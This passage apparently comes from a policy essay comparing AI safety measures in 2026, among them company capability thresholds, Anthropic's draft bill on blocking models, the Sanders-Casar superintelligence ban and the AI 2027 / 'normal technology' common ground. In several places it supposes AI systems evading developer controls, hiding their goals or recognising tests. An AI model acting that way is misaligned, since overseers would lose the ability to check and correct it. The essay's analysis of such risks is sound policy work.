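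The main objection, from the AI Futures Project's reply to the "normal technology" view of control, is that defences that stop criminals may not stop an attacker far more capable than the defenders. This is a reason not to rely on these defences alone against superintelligence, but hospitals still need them against weaker systems, which would come first and which people can misuse.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal bills described below mainly put duties on AI developers. General defences are also harder to carry out because they need action from thousands of hospitals, utilities and laboratories, many of which replace equipment slowly. Someone who shares Christiano's fear of a takeover within three years would expect much of this work to be unfinished by then.

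### Commitments triggered by measured capabilities

The main trigger policies are the promises companies make in their safety frameworks, such as the one that contributed to OpenAI's August pause.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives a regulator a role in such promises. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to define risk levels in advance, describe the safeguards each level requires, and go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The code is formally voluntary, but LawAI reports that the Commission will focus its enforcement of the AI Act on whether signatories follow the code, and has told them they can count on "increased trust". Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

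A supporter of the rule has to expect the warning sign to appear in time and the response to still work. The rule also has to specify what happens when the measurement is unclear. METR, for example, estimated one model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a company had promised to stop at 24 hours, nobody could have said whether that model had reached the limit. A company that stops when the upper end of the interval crosses the limit is assuming that a late stop is worse than a false alarm, while one that waits for the lower end is assuming the reverse.

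Critics of company frameworks object that the company sets the threshold, measures its own model against it and can change the rule when stopping becomes expensive. An outside evaluator such as METR can check the measurement, but stopping would still be expensive, and a company that expects its rivals to carry on has a strong reason to interpret an unclear result in its own favour.

### Government power to block a release

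In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay dangerous models. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic then circulated a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October.

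Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

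The threshold of fifty deaths is far lower than in any definition of AI catastrophe used so far, so someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still support the power. The requirement that the disaster be "imminent" is much harder to meet, because it makes a premise about timing part of the law. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in the next ten years, spread evenly. The chance in any given month is only about 1 in 1,200, so government lawyers might never be able to show that the disaster was imminent, even though the total risk was large.

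"Imminent" refers to the time left before the harm, but a regulator also needs to know how long it has to prevent that harm. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. The last chance to stop the model is just before publication, even if no one misuses it for three years. The draft's wording suits people who expect clear evidence of danger shortly before the harm, while officials can still act. It works poorly for those who fear a system that hides its goals, or harm that builds up slowly.

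Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the company's draft took its risk threshold directly from California law. The numbers match those in the California law, SB 53, but the draft also made imminence a condition for stopping a model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" and doesn't require it to be imminent. Under SB 53, an imminent danger of death or serious injury shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours.

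Anthropic's draft bill would give outside evaluators, whom the developer could pay, 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an "imminent enumerated risk", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That clause would not cover a serious danger two years away. The blocking test also omits AI that speeds up AI research, although Anthropic's June proposal had named it as one of four catastrophic risks. Such a model may hurt nobody itself, since the danger comes from the models it helps to build. Other parts of the draft address automated research, as Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

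Hashim also writes that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

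Leaving out the size of the feared harm could change the decision on whether to impose a block. Suppose a one-month block costs $1 billion in lost business and useful work. If the feared harm is also $1 billion, the block is worthwhile only if the harm is otherwise certain. If the feared harm is a $100 trillion catastrophe, a 1 in 100,000 chance of it is enough to justify the block.

The main objection to a stronger power to halt models is that officials could abuse it. Cimino, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), replied that halting a model is a substantial power and courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared it to emergency orders over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with advanced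 AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that American workplace law already allows a temporary order without notice to the employer. The government's restrictions on two Anthropic models in June support both men, because they show that officials can already act fast without a new law, and that the lack of a formal procedure lets them act arbitrarily.

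Both men accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a model. They disagree about whether it is worse to wrongly block a model or to wrongly allow one. The answer depends partly on how likely containment is to fail and partly on how much a person trusts the government.

The draft has not become law, and Anthropic is revising it. Cimino said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough", and that the company would discuss the other criticisms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei had not read the draft and thought his staff had gone beyond their task.

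### A pause or a ban

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not passed, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called the extent of its support unclear. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Sanders's office, the bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and reviews in place, and make it US policy to pursue international agreements. People who break the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison.

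The summary defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many researchers would call such systems AGI. A separate definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of whether it would try or how well its developer controlled it.

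According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the bill's text also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

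"Could lead to" and "imminent" are nearly opposite legal tests. The ban uses "could lead to", which requires neither a date nor a minimum probability, so read literally it comes close to the any-chance meaning of "possible". Reason objects that the bill would therefore outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can automate research and hack into computers, and hacking is on the bill's list of traits. They might answer that a law has to stop the steps towards superintelligence because waiting until the last step would be too late. That answer assumes that those steps lead to superintelligence fairly quickly and that no reliable warning will come in between.

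The pause and the permanent ban rest on different beliefs about containment. A pause that ends when a regulator has rules makes sense if developers can't contain advanced AI yet but might learn to, or if officials can learn to tell safe systems from dangerous ones. A permanent ban makes sense only if people will never be able to rely on containment, or if superintelligence isn't worth having even when contained. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says that a pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary and that an AI agency certainly is, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country.

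Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. *Reason* reports that he wants the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and hopes some Republicans will agree. He told the podcast *Machine Gods* that it could not go on unchecked until people had better control of the situation. His argument relies on a premise about containment, which new evidence could change. The existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so the narrower bill would have to distinguish AI that helps with research from AI that conducts it.

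The strongest objection to a ban in one country is that developers elsewhere may build the system anyway. As an invented example, suppose that without a US ban, American developers have a 90% chance of building a dangerous system by some date and, if they build it, a 20% chance of failing to contain it. The risk of catastrophe is then 18%. Suppose that with a ban, foreign developers have a 60% chance of building it by the same date. If they are just as likely to fail to contain it, the risk falls to 12%. If their chance of failing is 40%, the risk rises to 24%, and the ban makes a catastrophe more likely even though it delays the system. A supporter of a national ban therefore needs a view about other countries as well as about AI.

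Sanders and Casar accept that international agreements are needed, and some company heads have made their support conditional on them. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. Amodei favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. These statements commit them to little while nobody expects the condition to be met.

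### What opponents have agreed on

In July 2025, people from both sides of the "normal technology" dispute met at a workshop, looked for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The workshop led to a joint article by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. Its other authors included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon becomes superintelligent.

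The two sides still disagreed about timing. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can match top humans at virtually everything, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. But all of them thought that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, it would not be normal at all.

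The Asterisk article sets out six points of agreement that bear on policy:

- Developers should work on alignment and also prepare controls that don't depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that alignment helps but that other controls will do much of the work. The *AI 2027* authors expect those controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they consider alignment essential.
- Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. The *AI 2027* authors might allow it later, after rigorous proof that an AI is trustworthy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a job for people.
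- Developers should disclose their safety measures, admit independent auditors during and after training, and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. Both sides think this makes development safer however fast AI improves.
- Governments should hire technical experts. Both sides want officials who can evaluate models and organise defences that AI companies can't provide themselves.
- Businesses and public bodies should generally adopt useful AI. Both sides expect immediate benefits, practical knowledge of AI's weaknesses and better tools for defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a technology's effects come through its adoption.
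- Governments should watch for rapid AI progress in secret. The *AI 2027* authors fear an intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect shortages of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent one, but they admit that they might be wrong and that secrecy would get in the way of oversight in either case.

These points support disclosure, public testing and general defences, the three least demanding kinds of policy. The list doesn't include a power to block releases or a pause. The agreement is good evidence that people with very different timelines can support the same measures, but it comes from a handful of authors who were willing to write together, and LeCun and Yampolskiy were not among them. Some of the agreement may also be temporary, because the *AI 2027* team expects ordinary controls to stop working at about the time strong AGI arrives.

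### Two complaints about the cheap measures

Some critics complain that small duties grow into expensive regulation before anyone has evidence that they work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises this objection to a federal bill that would have a government centre write voluntary standards. It argues that purchasing rules, liability law and other companies' expectations could make those standards compulsory in practice, and that cautious developers might then restrict lawful speech. The EU's code shows how this can happen, since signing is voluntary but the Commission uses the code to decide how it enforces the law. In another example, California legislators wrote a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion for a disclosure law, and a year later the same threshold appeared in a draft about blocking models.

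Cheap measures can also weaken existing rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Grande 2026, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). TensorFeed argued that the draft would replace SB 53's enforceable duties with plans checked against voluntary standards. A revised version, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July. Rules have therefore not become steadily stricter so far, but this history still gives opponents of regulation a reason to ask for limits and expiry dates in the first law.

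The opposite complaint is that such measures are far too small if dangerous AI is near. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, a measure that removes 2% of it still leaves a risk of 49%. Hashim points out that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027, yet the company's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override many state laws, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

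For some people worried about AI risk, a weak law is worse than no law. They lose nothing by supporting a disclosure law that leaves room for stricter rules later, but they may lose a better law if it blocks state action and uses up Congress's willingness to legislate. Cimino acknowledged that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't limit regulation elsewhere, so AI bills often include such limits. Congress may not pass even a modest law soon. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Disagreements with Anthropic later put it on hold, according to Newsquawk (2026).

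### The six kinds of policy compared

The table gives the least that a supporter has to believe. Many supporters believe more.

| Policy | Example and status in late 2026 | Possibility | Timing | Containment | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection | SB 53, in force; RAISE Act, due in January 2027 | AI could do serious harm | no view needed | outsiders can use what they learn | developers can't report what they don't notice |
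| Public testing | US vetting before release, voluntary | AI could do serious harm | there is time to build the capacity | tests can reveal danger | models may recognise tests |
| Defences against many threats | screening of DNA orders, under revision since 2025 | no view needed where ordinary threats justify the cost | there is time to install them | society can limit the damage | they may fail against far more capable AI |
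| Commitments triggered by capabilities | company frameworks and the EU code, both voluntary | AI could reach the dangerous level | the sign comes before the harm | the agreed response still works | companies judge their own results |
| Power to block a release | Anthropic's draft bill, under revision | AI could kill 50 people or do $1 billion of damage | the harm is "imminent", under the draft's test | developers may release unsafe models, and officials can tell | officials may abuse the power, or act too late |
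| Pause or ban | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced but not passed | catastrophe is likely enough to justify a very high cost | waiting for clearer evidence is unsafe | for a pause, developers can't contain it yet; for a permanent ban, people can never rely on containment | other countries may build it anyway |
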